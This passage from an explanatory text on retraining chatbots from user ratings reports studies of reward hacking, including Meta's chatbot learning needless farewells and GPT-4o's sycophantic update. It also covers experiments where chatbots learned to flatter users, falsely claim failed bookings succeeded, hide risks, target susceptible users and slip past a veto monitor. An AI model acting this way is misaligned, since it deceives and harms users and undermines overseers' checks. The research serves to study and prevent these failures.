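Suppose a model drafts five answers to the watering question, with scores of 0.91, 0.62, 0.40, 0.15 and 0.08. If $\tau=0.8$, the first answer becomes the training target. If the best draft had scored 0.62, the question would add nothing to the training set, which is better than teaching the chatbot a mediocre answer.

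Choosing among drafts can't help when none of them is good. If each draft has an independent chance $p$ of being good, the chance of getting at least one good draft is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

Rejection sampling produces the fewest good targets for the questions that the chatbot handles worst. If a third of the drafts for a question are good, ten drafts include at least one good one 98% of the time. If only 1% are good, ten drafts include one about 10% of the time, and it would take about 230 drafts to raise that to 90%.

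The minimum score is supposed to filter out these hopeless cases, but the reward model makes mistakes too. Suppose it passes 88% of good drafts and 12% of bad ones. When half of the drafts are good, 88% of those that pass are good. When 1% are good, only 7% of those that pass are good, yet at least one draft in ten passes about three-quarters of the time. Writing more drafts makes it more likely that a good one exists, but also that a bad one slips through. (The calculation assumes independent mistakes. Drafts from one model tend to resemble each other, so the real figures would differ.)

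Developers can set a stricter minimum for accepting drafts, or get drafts from a stronger model, as Nie and colleagues do with their 405-billion-parameter versions. They also compare accepted and rejected drafts on features such as length, formatting, emojis and stock phrases like "I feel like". If accepted drafts contain far more emojis, for example, the reward model may be selecting for emojis instead of quality.

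### The FITS comparison

Xu and colleagues compared rejection sampling with several alternatives in *Learning New Skills after Deployment*. For their dataset, FITS (Feedback for Interactive Talk & Search), 152 crowdworkers first proposed 1,108 tasks for a chatbot with internet access, such as finding child-friendly resorts in Nassau or choosing gravel for a driveway. Crowdworkers then tried to complete these tasks by chatting with a bot.

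After each reply, the crowdworker marked it satisfactory or not. If it was unsatisfactory, they described the problem in words and chose a cause from a menu. Depending on the cause, they then wrote a better search query, picked out the relevant search results, or wrote a better reply. The bot used this help in its next turn, so that one failure didn't ruin the rest of the conversation. The full dataset has over 210,000 messages from more than 14,000 conversations.

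The researchers trained two chatbots on this feedback, each with about 3 billion parameters. BlenderBot 2 searches the internet and replies. SeeKeR also searches, but writes out the relevant knowledge before replying. Crowdworkers then chatted with each trained version, judging every reply and rating the whole conversation out of 5.

| Training method | BlenderBot 2: good replies | BlenderBot 2: rating | SeeKeR: good replies | SeeKeR: rating |
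|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 33.2% | 3.09 | 49.3% | 3.52 |
| Reranking at run time | 36.1% | 3.00 | 53.7% | 3.55 |
| Fine-tuning on top-ranked drafts | 36.4% | 2.83 | – | – |
| Fine-tuning on written complaints | 37.0% | 3.22 | 51.3% | 3.55 |
| DIRECTOR with good and bad labels | 37.8% | 3.07 | 55.5% | 3.48 |
| Fine-tuning on human-written replies | 40.3% | 3.37 | 52.2% | 3.47 |
| Fixes for searches, results and replies | 42.0% | 3.35 | 56.7% | 3.64 |
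| DIRECTOR with labels and all these fixes | 47.0% | 3.38 | 59.1% | 3.73 |

Fine-tuning BlenderBot 2 on its own top-ranked drafts gave about the same share of good replies as reranking, without having to generate several drafts for each user. But the conversation rating fell from 3.09 to 2.83, the lowest of any BlenderBot 2 version. F1 overlap with human-written replies also fell, from 14.7 to 14.2 on familiar tasks and from 15.3 to 14.3 on new ones. The model was trained on the top draft for each context, and no minimum score is reported. Since only a third of BlenderBot 2's ordinary replies were good, many of the top drafts were probably bad, which may explain the decline.

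For BlenderBot 2, training on human-written replies worked better than any method that used only good and bad labels. For SeeKeR, reranking and DIRECTOR both produced more good replies than training on human-written ones did. This fits the formula above, because about half of SeeKeR's replies were good, so there were more good drafts to choose from. Human-written replies may matter less as chatbots improve, though two chatbots are too few to establish a trend.

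Fixing the search worked better than fixing the reply alone for both chatbots. When a poor search query causes a bad reply, correcting the query teaches the chatbot how to find the answer instead of only what the answer was.

### JUICER's reply corrector

Human-written replies are expensive, and ordinary users rarely supply them. Shi and colleagues therefore trained a model to write them, using the complaints in FITS. To imitate a product with sparse feedback, they kept the ratings and corrections for only 20% of the chatbot's replies in the training data, which left 7,768 labelled replies and 1,376 human-written corrections. They kept all the written complaints, since these are part of the conversation. JUICER has four steps:

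1. Train a satisfaction classifier and a reply corrector on the labelled 20%.
2. Use the classifier to label the other 80% good or bad.
3. Use the corrector to rewrite the bad replies.
4. Retrain the chatbot on the good replies and the rewrites.

The corrector, a model with 3 billion parameters, takes the conversation, the bad reply and the complaint as input and learns to produce the better reply. In one example, the chatbot said that the English fought the French in the Wars of the Roses. The user objected that the search results contradicted this, and the corrector's version named the houses of York and Lancaster. In another example, from the public BlenderBot 3 site, a user said goodnight and the chatbot replied with a remark about science fiction. The user suggested saying goodnight back, and the corrector wrote "Have a good night!"

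Shi and colleagues found more training examples where the chatbot gave a bad reply, received a complaint and then gave a good reply. Adding these "self-corrections" raised the corrector's F1 overlap with human-written replies from 16.2 to 20.2, close to the 21.8 from training on all the human corrections in FITS. Without the complaint as input, the corrector reached 18.4. However, the chatbot often had help correcting itself. FITS fed the crowdworkers' search queries and chosen results into the next turn, and sometimes copied in their corrected reply word for word. The self-corrections may therefore include some of the human-written corrections that the experiment was meant to hide. In an ordinary log, the chatbot's second attempts would have no such help.

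In step 3, the corrector writes 60 candidates for each bad reply, and the classifier picks the one most likely to be good. If the classifier rates all 60 as bad, JUICER skips that turn. At least one candidate passed for 16,893 of the 16,989 bad replies (99.4%), but this is weak evidence that the candidates were good. No user has responded to a new candidate, so the classifier can't use the user's next message, and a classifier given only the context and the reply had a balanced accuracy of about 75%. If it wrongly passes a quarter of bad candidates and its mistakes are independent, at least one of 60 bad candidates will almost certainly pass.

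JUICER also filters out complaints that are too vague to act on. It uses Sentence-BERT, a model that represents sentences as vectors, to measure the similarity between each complaint and the chatbot's next reply in the log. High similarity suggests that the complaint was specific enough for the chatbot to follow, such as a suggestion to return to the subject of fruit drinks. About 62% of cases passed this filter.

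The table compares the retrained versions of BlenderBot 2, again judged by crowdworkers in conversation.

| Training data | Good replies | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 33.2% | 3.09 |
| Human corrections from the labelled 20% | 39.4% | 2.89 |
| JUICER without the filter for vague complaints | 41.4% | 3.08 |
| JUICER | 41.9% | 3.06 |
| JUICER with DIRECTOR | 45.5% | 3.34 |
| Best method with all the labels | 47.0% | 3.38 |

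JUICER came within 1.5 points of the best method that had all the labels. But human corrections alone account for 6.2 of its first 8.7 points of improvement, and the filter accounts for only half a point. Crowdworkers didn't evaluate a version without the rewrites, but automatic tests suggest the rewrites helped modestly, raising F1 overlap from 15.8 to 16.2 on familiar tasks and from 17.9 to 18.5 on new ones. Using the bad replies as negative examples through DIRECTOR added another 3.6 points and was the only change that clearly raised the conversation rating.

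Comparing a bad reply with its correction also makes it easier to penalise the right words. If the chatbot wrote "I like watermelons too!" before changing the subject, and the correction keeps that sentence, the sentence was presumably fine. Shi and colleagues tried a version of DIRECTOR that labels shared words as good, even in the bad reply. About 28% of the words and word pieces in bad replies also appeared in the correction. With this version, 47.8% of replies were good, though its rating was slightly lower, at 3.25.

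### Finding complaints in ordinary conversations

JUICER relies on complaints both to recognise bad replies and to fix them. FITS has a complaint for every bad reply, but Shi and colleagues acknowledge that real deployments may have far fewer. A thumbs-down without a comment gives the corrector no indication of what was wrong.

Estimates of how often users complain depend on what counts as a complaint. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to classify user messages in WildChat, and 26.5% were new attempts at a request with some feedback, including added detail or clarification. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used a narrower definition and found dissatisfaction in only 9% of WildChat's multi-turn conversations. Automatic detection is also unreliable. Liu and colleagues labelled every user message in a sample of conversations by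 hand and compared the results with those from their GPT-4o-mini prompt. The prompt found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

*WildFeedback* replaces JUICER's trained corrector with a general-purpose language model. GPT-4 looks for complaints using nine signs of dissatisfaction, such as asking for a revision or pointing out a factual error. It then summarises what the user wants, for example precise answers that aren't too elementary, and writes a new reply, instructed by that summary and a reminder to be safe. The new reply and the original form a preference pair. *WildFeedback* made 20,281 pairs this way, then fine-tuned three small models on the new replies and ran DPO on the pairs.

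All three models improved by 10.6 to 11.3 points on AlpacaEval. In a comparison dataset that used no user complaints, GPT-4 wrote two replies to each prompt and picked the better one. Models trained on a similar number of these pairs improved by 8.2 to 11.9 points, so most of the gain seems to come from learning from GPT-4. The two datasets also had different prompts, so even the small advantage that two of the models got from *WildFeedback* may have come from its prompts rather than the complaints.

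The original replies in these conversations would have been poor training targets for a newer model. Some came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, and many had displeased the user. Kleine Buening and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 4B on them as a check, and its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9% to 18.9%.

### Testing whether the complaint helps

To isolate the effect of the complaint, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write two replacements for each bad reply, one based only on the user's original request and one based on the request, the bad reply and the complaint. They then fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, on about 20,000 replacements of each type. They tested the models on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions written by researchers (92 tokens on average), and WildBench, which has real requests, often with detailed instructions (499 tokens on average). Higher scores are better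 on both.

| Training data from WildChat | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Logged replies, labelled good or bad (KTO) | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New replies to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New replies where users complained, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
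| New replies where users complained, complaint shown | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Showing GPT-4o-mini the complaint helped both models on the short questions in MT-Bench but hurt both on the long ones in WildBench, where Vicuna ended up worse than before training. With conversations from a second source, LMSYS, doing so helped only Vicuna on MT-Bench and again hurt both models on WildBench. New replies to random requests worked at least as well on WildBench as new replies to requests that had drawn complaints. A developer with access to a stronger model can therefore get much of the benefit by having it answer ordinary requests, without first finding bad replies.

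The complaint may hurt because it contains information that the chatbot won't have when it answers. In the example of the pasta recipe that should have been vegan, training pairs a request that never mentioned veganism with a vegan rewrite, so the chatbot learns to guess at unstated wishes. Liu and colleagues suggest that this does more harm on WildBench because its requests already state what the user wants, so a chatbot that guesses will follow them less closely.

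A language model judge assigned the scores. Don-Yehiya and colleagues, responding to this study, argue that such judges often miss genuine corrections. That could have hidden some of the benefit, but it doesn't easily explain why the complaint helped on one benchmark and hurt on the other when the same judge scored both.

Jin and colleagues got better results by giving the chatbot the missing information. They summarised each user's preferences from earlier conversations and included the summary in the training input. If the summary says that the user is vegan, a vegan recipe is a sensible target. Their model, Llama 3.1 8B, rewrote its own replies without help from a stronger model, and they used DPO to train it to prefer each rewrite to the original. To test it, they had OpenAI's o3 judge how a particular user would rate the model's replies against ChatGPT's originals. The untrained model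 won 32.5% of comparisons. It won 46.3% after training on replies regenerated without the complaint, and 52.0% after training on rewrites that used the complaint.

On benchmarks that don't involve a particular user, the complaint made little difference. AlpacaEval scores were 35.2% with it and 34.7% without, and Arena-Hard scores were 51.2 and 50.0. This makes sense if much of what users ask for in a follow-up is personal.

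Rewrites need the same kind of screening as drafts in rejection sampling. Jin and colleagues discarded any rewrite that a reward model scored below the original, and applied a second filter for overall quality. The model improved by 23.4 points on the user-based test with filtering and by 2.5 points without it.

A complaint can be useful without containing the answer. Jin and colleagues took 10,000 incorrect solutions to maths problems and simulated users who pointed out only where the mistake was, with remarks such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error". After Llama rewrote the solutions and was trained on the results, its average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. A maths problem has the same correct answer whoever asks it, so whether a rewrite is correct doesn't depend on anything the user revealed later. Rewrites that fix errors of fact or logic should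 therefore be safer to use as general training targets than rewrites that suit a user's taste, which belong in training only when the input also states the preference.

When users don't explain their dissatisfaction, a developer could ask them for the reason separately. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) includes separate instructions for rewriting a disliked reply from a record of the user's thoughts and from the next message. Such records could explain a thumbs-down left without a comment, but users would have to be willing to provide them.

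## Optimising a chatbot directly against predicted ratings

Rejection sampling and rewriting both produce a fixed set of training targets, which the developer can read and filter before the chatbot learns from them. Reinforcement learning has no fixed set, because the chatbot keeps writing new replies as its weights change. Over thousands of rounds, training favours whatever raises the predicted rating, which includes both good answers and replies that exploit the reward model's mistakes. A mistake that affected one logged reply in a thousand can come to affect a large share of what the chatbot writes.

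### How optimisation magnifies a small advantage

Developers usually restrain the search by penalising the chatbot for drifting away from its original behaviour. With $\pi_0$ for the original chatbot and $\pi$ for the one in training, the aim is to maximise

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\frac1\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

The first term is the average score of the chatbot's replies to $x$. The second, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the probabilities of its replies have moved. A larger $\beta$ weakens the penalty, so training pushes harder towards high scores. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the exact solution of this problem to work out which habits will spread:

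$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac1Z\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}.$$

Training multiplies each reply's original probability by $e^{\beta r}$, and $Z$ makes the results add up to 1. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's replies contain a needless compliment, and the reward model scores them $\delta$ higher than equally good replies without one. Training then multiplies the odds of a compliment by $e^{\beta\delta}$. The share of replies with a compliment rises to 2.7% if $\beta\delta=1$, 17% if $\beta\delta=3$, and 60% if $\beta\delta=5$. These differences can come from changing $\beta$ alone, with the same bias in the reward model.

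A habit becomes more common if the average of $e^{\beta r}$ is higher among replies that have it than among replies that don't. That average depends heavily on the highest scores, so strong optimisation can have the opposite effect to weak optimisation. For example, suppose 10% of a chatbot's replies are flattering. Honest replies all score 1, while 99% of the flattering ones score 0 and the other 1% score 10. Flattering replies average only 0.1, and with $\beta=0.1$ their share falls to 9.3%, but with $\beta=1$ it rises to 90%. A short, gentle training run may therefore be a poor predictor of what a longer one will do.

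Picking the best of several drafts has a similar effect. If the reward model always picks a draft with a compliment when there is one, choosing from four drafts raises the share of compliments from 1% to 3.9%. The share grows much more if the developer trains the chatbot to imitate the chosen replies and repeats the process. With perfect imitation, it reaches 15% after two rounds, 47% after three and 92% after four.

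### Meta's predicted hearts

Before using predicted reactions as a reward for the Meta AI chatbot, Han and colleagues had to choose which reaction to use. They compared new users' first-day reactions with whether those users were still active 8 to 14 days later. A 10-point increase in the share of hearts a user left was associated with 8% higher odds of staying active, compared with 5% higher odds for thumbs-ups and 7% lower odds for thumbs-downs. This is a fairly weak reason to prefer hearts, because cheerful people may leave more hearts and also come back more often. But hearts were also common enough to train on and hard to misinterpret.

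The resulting reward model, P[Love], estimates the probability that a reply gets a heart. In the training data, users typically gave hearts to encouraging messages, friendly endings and factual answers that seemed correct. However, the model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, so Han and colleagues expected training on it to improve only a chatbot's tone and style. It also gave low scores to some justified refusals, because users rarely gave refusals a heart. Filtering the training data with a safety classifier barely helped, so the researchers left the data unfiltered and relied on a separate safety reward.

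They then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on three tasks at once, each with its own reward model and prompts. The helpfulness reward came from annotators' comparisons, the safety reward from experts' judgements of harmful replies, and the heart reward from P[Love], applied to prompts from real users. The weights were fixed at 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, while hearts were weighted at 0, 0.1 or 0.3. A KL penalty limited how far the model drifted from its starting point.

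Finally, they randomly assigned users of Meta AI to one of the three versions. The table combines the results of this live test with scores on fixed sets of prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Helpfulness score | Unsafe replies | Wrongful refusals | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 14.9% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 13.8% | 2.0% |
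| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 14.6% | 2.8% |

Han and colleagues describe the falls in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but these percentages are hard to interpret because scores from a reward model trained on pairs have no natural zero. The differences between scores are more informative. If the scores kept their original scale, a gap of 0.07 implies that annotators would prefer the baseline's reply in about 52% of comparisons. The gap of 0.25 at the higher weight implies about 56%, a noticeable but moderate loss.

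The gain in hearts is small in absolute terms. Each version answered about a million prompts, so the baseline, at a rate of 0.1%, would have received roughly 1,000 hearts, the middle version 1,097 and the most heavily optimised version 1,280. The 95% confidence interval for the increase over the baseline is 1% to 19% for the middle version and 19% to 37% for the most optimised one. These intervals are calculated as if every message were independent, but one user can leave several hearts, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat greater.

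Replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, where a warmer tone may be a real improvement.

### Where the farewells came from

Users of Meta AI often leave a heart as they finish a conversation. In the training data for the reward model P[Love], messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one. The user had usually already decided to leave, which led to both the farewell and the heart. The reward model learned only that farewells and hearts go together. During reinforcement learning, the chatbot then started saying goodbye to people who weren't leaving.

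When one user greeted the chatbot, it replied that it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. Another user typed gibberish and got a new goodbye after every message. Both optimised versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Pang and colleagues had seen the opposite with BlenderBot, which asked more questions when they selected replies that kept people talking, even though ratings and continued conversation both seem like reasonable measures of satisfaction.

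The farewells probably contributed little to the increase in hearts. At the higher weight, the chatbot wrote about 21,000 more replies containing "bye" per million. If each had twice the usual chance of a heart, they would account for only about 21 of the 280 extra hearts. The rest presumably came from the warmer tone. So a bad habit can become common even when it adds little to the total reward.

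Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking, in the form of repeated goodbyes, only at a weight of 0.3. But more than half of the increase in "bye" had already occurred at 0.1, compared with only about a third of the increase in hearts. Lowering the weight therefore made the habit less obtrusive but did not remove it.

### Predicted thumbs-ups in Meta's character chatbots

Nie and colleagues found a similar problem with thumbs-ups. They trained models to predict five user signals: hearts, thumbs-ups, thumbs-downs, written feedback, and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. The models for thumbs-ups and continuation were the most reliable and tended to agree with the annotator-trained preference model about which chatbot was better. Nie and colleagues still decided not to use them as rewards in reinforcement learning.

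Users tended to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where phrases like "thank you" and "have a good night" are common, so a chatbot could raise its score with farewells like Meta AI's. Because users rarely rated clarifying questions, optimising for the score would also teach it to answer vague requests at length instead of asking what the user meant.

The other biases come from the conversation. The reward model could rely on the user's earlier mood, and it could also predict many ratings just by recognising the type of conversation, because the share of positive ratings differed between, for example, romantic role-play and image generation. Neither shortcut directly favours one reply to a message over another. But when a reward model can predict ratings this way, training does less to teach it what makes a reply good, so its comparisons between replies may be little better than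 noise, which strong optimisation then amplifies.

Nie and colleagues therefore use the two signals only to help rank drafts in rejection sampling, where they can inspect the chosen replies before training on them. They did this partly because an earlier version of the chatbot had overfitted its reward model.

Some unwanted behaviours that grow during reinforcement learning have causes other than the reward model. In another experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from replies before scoring them, so the reward model could not favour emojis. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 in 120 training steps. They attribute this to the chatbot copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation, and now clean the training prompts as well as the reward model's data.

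### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update of GPT-4o is the best-known failure involving thumbs ratings. The company began releasing it on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, a process that took about 24 hours.

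OpenAI published two explanations. In the shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In the second, published on 2 May, it said it had combined the thumbs reward with several other changes in training, including new uses of memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

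Suppose the main reward scores an honest reply 0.2 points higher than a flattering one, and two new changes to the reward each shift the difference by 0.15 points towards the flattering reply. The honest reply would still score higher with either change alone, but with both, the flattering reply would score 0.1 points higher, and reinforcement learning would keep pushing the model towards flattery.

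OpenAI's automatic tests of chat quality looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. This was weak evidence, because OpenAI's measures in such trials included thumbs ratings, and a model trained partly to get thumbs-ups should be expected to get more of them. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

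Afterwards, the company said it would treat problems with personality, honesty and reliability as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was only qualitative. It added tests for sycophancy, gave hands-on testing more influence and planned trials with volunteers before launch. It also promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight when using feedback.

OpenAI's statement that the ratings probably amplified the flattery is plausible, especially given Meta's results. But outsiders can't tell how much of the problem the ratings caused, because OpenAI hasn't published the weight of the thumbs reward or a comparison with a version trained without it. OpenAI still described the signal as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

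### How strongly people favour agreement

The simplest explanation for sycophancy is that people reward chatbots for agreeing with them. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested this on three sets of human comparisons between replies. A language model graded how much each reply agreed with the user. The table shows the percentage of cases where people preferred the reply that agreed more, minus the percentage where they preferred the one that agreed less.

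| Claim in the user's message | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or personal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or personal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Chatbot Arena is the closest of the three to thumbs ratings, because its votes come from ordinary users judging replies to their own messages. These users preferred agreement only weakly overall, and much of that preference was harmless, since a chatbot should agree with a valid claim. But they favoured agreement most when they had made an invalid claim about morals or relationships. The researchers reported any category with more than 100 comparisons, and if this one was near that minimum, its margin of error would be about 13 points. The result is still worrying, because flattery can do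 the most damage in these conversations.

Optimisation can amplify a weak preference. In Chatbot Arena, people preferred the more agreeable reply in 28.4% of cases and the less agreeable one in 19.8%, with the rest tied. A reward model that learned this preference as a constant bonus would give the more agreeable reply an extra $\log(28.4/19.8)\approx0.36$ points. After optimisation with $\beta=5$, a chatbot that originally agreed with a false claim 20% of the time would agree about 60% of the time. Real reward models also learn to score accurate replies higher, so this calculation is more an illustration of the risk than a forecast.

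Some people also defend flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) collected users' posts about ChatGPT, including one by a mental health professional who supported its affirming style. Another user reported that ChatGPT's flattery had left them "deeply convinced" that a project would succeed. That user might well have given the flattering responses a thumbs-up at the time.

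### Models that learned whom to manipulate

Meta's reward model wrongly scored farewells as a sign of satisfaction, and the chatbot learned to exploit the error. A more accurate reward model could fix this, but it wouldn't help if users rate harmful replies highly. Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied this second problem in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Their simulated users rated the replies directly, so there was no separate reward model to mispredict the ratings.

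The researchers started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, a model with safety training, and usually had another copy of it play the users. In each round, the chatbot held 160 conversations per environment, and the simulated users rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the ten best-rated conversations as thumbs-ups and the ten worst as thumbs-downs, then trained the chatbot on them with KTO. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

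They tested four situations, and harmful behaviour developed in all of them:

- In therapy conversations, users wanted approval for habits such as gambling or drinking, and the chatbot learned to give it. It told one gambler that selling medication from the pharmacy where she worked was "more like a temporary loan".
- When asked to book tickets, the chatbot always got an error that the user couldn't see. It learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to question whether the user should travel at all.
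- When users were unsure whether to do something risky, it learned to leave out the dangers.
- In political conversations, it learned to agree strongly with the user, however extreme the view.

At first, every simulated user rewarded this behaviour, which is unrealistic. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users, most of whom rated harmful advice badly. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and gave harmful advice almost exclusively to them. This strategy raised the average rating the most because it pleased both groups.

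The descriptions mentioned traits such as gullibility, which made susceptible users easy to spot. The chatbot learned even faster when the descriptions differed only in favourite colour, red for susceptible users and blue for the others. In another version, both groups opened with identical messages, so the chatbot had to tell them apart from their later replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with others. Half of the users in these extra tests were susceptible, so the tests don't show how well the chatbot could find a rare group without obvious clues.

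Standard tests mostly failed to detect the problem. Scores on benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language often barely changed after training, and didn't change at all when only 2% of users were susceptible. These scores are averages over ordinary prompts, so they can't reveal behaviour that appears only with a few people.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data, did little to reduce harm in therapy conversations, even when those examples made up 75% of the data. It did improve benchmark scores, which made a harmful model look safer.

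They then had GPT-4o-mini read each conversation and veto harmful ones before training. This often helped, but no version of the veto worked well in every task. In the booking task, the veto stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead. The veto model missed many of these subtler replies, even though it could see the hidden error and its instructions listed hiding errors as an example of deception. In the therapy and political tasks, the veto removed most of the openly harmful examples, but the chatbot still became harmful by learning from borderline ones that passed.

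These experiments show what can happen but don't measure how often it happens in real products. All the users were simulated, the booking tool failed every time, and in the conversations about risky actions, users who took the risk always had a good experience. However, a large product could easily have a small group of users who reward bad advice, and the same behaviour developed in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

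### When safety training helps

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) extended these experiments to 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They used three of the four situations, leaving out the bookings, and made half of the users susceptible in each. They also switched to group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several replies to the same message and rewards each according to how it compares with the others. They used a separate model to measure how much more harmful the replies to susceptible users were.

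Larger models were safer in the therapy conversations, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and harm, but more harmful when giving advice about risky actions (+0.81) and discussing politics (+0.72). To find out why, the researchers gradually changed the advice task to resemble the therapy task. Telling the chatbot that it was a therapist removed the clear link between size and harm. The link reversed only when they also stated users' vulnerabilities explicitly and removed differences in writing style between the two groups. Larger models seem to be better both at acting on explicit warnings and at detecting from someone's tone that they want approval.

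The protection in therapy conversations came from safety training, not from size alone. Two 7-billion-parameter models without such training became about as harmful as the smallest chat models. Eshuijs and colleagues suggest that safety training helps because reinforcement learning can only reward replies that the chatbot writes, and a well-trained chatbot rarely writes harmful ones. GRPO may preserve this protection better than the earlier method, which picked the ten best conversations out of 160 and so could promote one rare harmful reply. GRPO compares only a handful of replies to one message.

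A developer can't easily check for this protection in advance. Several models showed no extra harm towards susceptible users at the start and then diverged during training. Most safety benchmarks didn't predict the outcome either. The exception was a sycophancy benchmark, which predicted harm well in the advice task (−0.87, with higher scores meaning less sycophancy) but not in the therapy task. All the models were small by current standards, so it is unclear which pattern a leading model would follow.

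Optimising for ratings also led some of the models to behave well. In both advice settings, replies that asked the user a question got higher ratings, so the chatbot could please even susceptible users without encouraging them.

### Weights, constraints and penalties

The simplest remedy is to give predicted ratings a small weight, as Han and colleagues did after comparing several weights. But in a weighted sum, a high score on one measure can always make up for a low score on another. Suppose a direct answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for hearts, while a warm farewell scores 0.4 and 2. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the farewell wins by 0.88 to 0.70. Lowering the weight on hearts to 0.1 puts the answer ahead by 0.70 to 0.48, but only until the chatbot learns to produce a farewell with a high enough P[Love] score to overtake it.

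Han and colleagues suggest using helpfulness as a constraint instead. The chatbot would get credit for predicted hearts only if the reply's helpfulness score was high enough. With a minimum of 0.8, the farewell in this example would get no credit, however high its heart score, but a farewell to someone who was really leaving could still pass. They left this idea for future work, and in their own training the helpfulness and heart rewards applied to different prompts. The constraint would depend on the helpfulness model, which can also make mistakes.

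Shapira and colleagues propose a penalty aimed at one known fault, agreement with false claims. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the original chatbot's agreeing replies to a message, and $m_0$ the average over its other replies. If $m_1$ is larger, subtracting

$$\lambda=\frac1\beta\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

from the score of every agreeing reply is just enough to stop training from making agreement more common. In the earlier example with rare but very high-scoring flattery, $\lambda$ is about 4.4 at $\beta=1$, and it keeps the flattering share at 10% instead of letting it rise to 90%. Among all chatbots that meet this condition, the result stays as close as possible to the one that ordinary training would have produced, so it should keep most of the other benefits.

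The penalty requires a reliable way to recognise both the false claim and the agreement with it. It stops sycophancy from increasing but does not reduce what was already there. It also would not have affected the farewells on Meta AI, which nobody had listed as a fault before training.

### Users or annotators

The best argument for optimising against users' reactions is that annotators can't fully represent users. An annotator following a company's guidelines may not notice that a reply is cold, or that a joke suits one person and annoys another. The increase in hearts shows that optimising against predicted ratings can change how real people respond, at least on the measure the reward model was trained to predict.

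Annotators also have some of the same weaknesses. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found the strongest overall preference for agreement in HH-RLHF, where paid crowdworkers judged the replies. Using a language model as the judge doesn't necessarily solve the problem. When the researchers trained a small Llama model with grading instructions that emphasised values such as empathy and social harmony, it agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than when the instructions played those values down.

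However, annotators have an important advantage over users as a source of rewards. As Williams and colleagues point out, a chatbot usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its reply, so it has to learn tricks that work on most annotators. It has a lot of information about the user it is talking to, including anything stored in its memory, so it can learn a different trick for each kind of person.

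Ratings are also more reliable for some qualities of a reply than for others. When users rate a reply, they know whether it was on topic and whether they liked its tone, but they often don't know whether a fact was right or whether a booking made out of their sight went through. They can't yet know whether the advice was good. A predicted rating is therefore a more reasonable reward for style than for accuracy or the quality of advice, which need separate checks.

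OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction might help with advice, since some consequences of advice become clear later. But Han and colleagues caution that long-term signals such as retention are much harder to predict from individual replies.

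## Testing whether the retrained system is better

The easiest way to test a retrained chatbot is to count how many of its new replies the reward model marks as good, but this count will probably rise whether or not the replies improved, because the chatbot has just trained on that model's labels. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), which used a grading rubric as the reward, treats the rubric's own score as uninformative for this reason and instead scores the final answers with two judges from other model families.

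### Circular evaluation

Let $g$ be the share of replies that are really good, $a$ the share of good replies that the reward model passes, and $f$ the share of bad replies that it passes. The share it marks as good is

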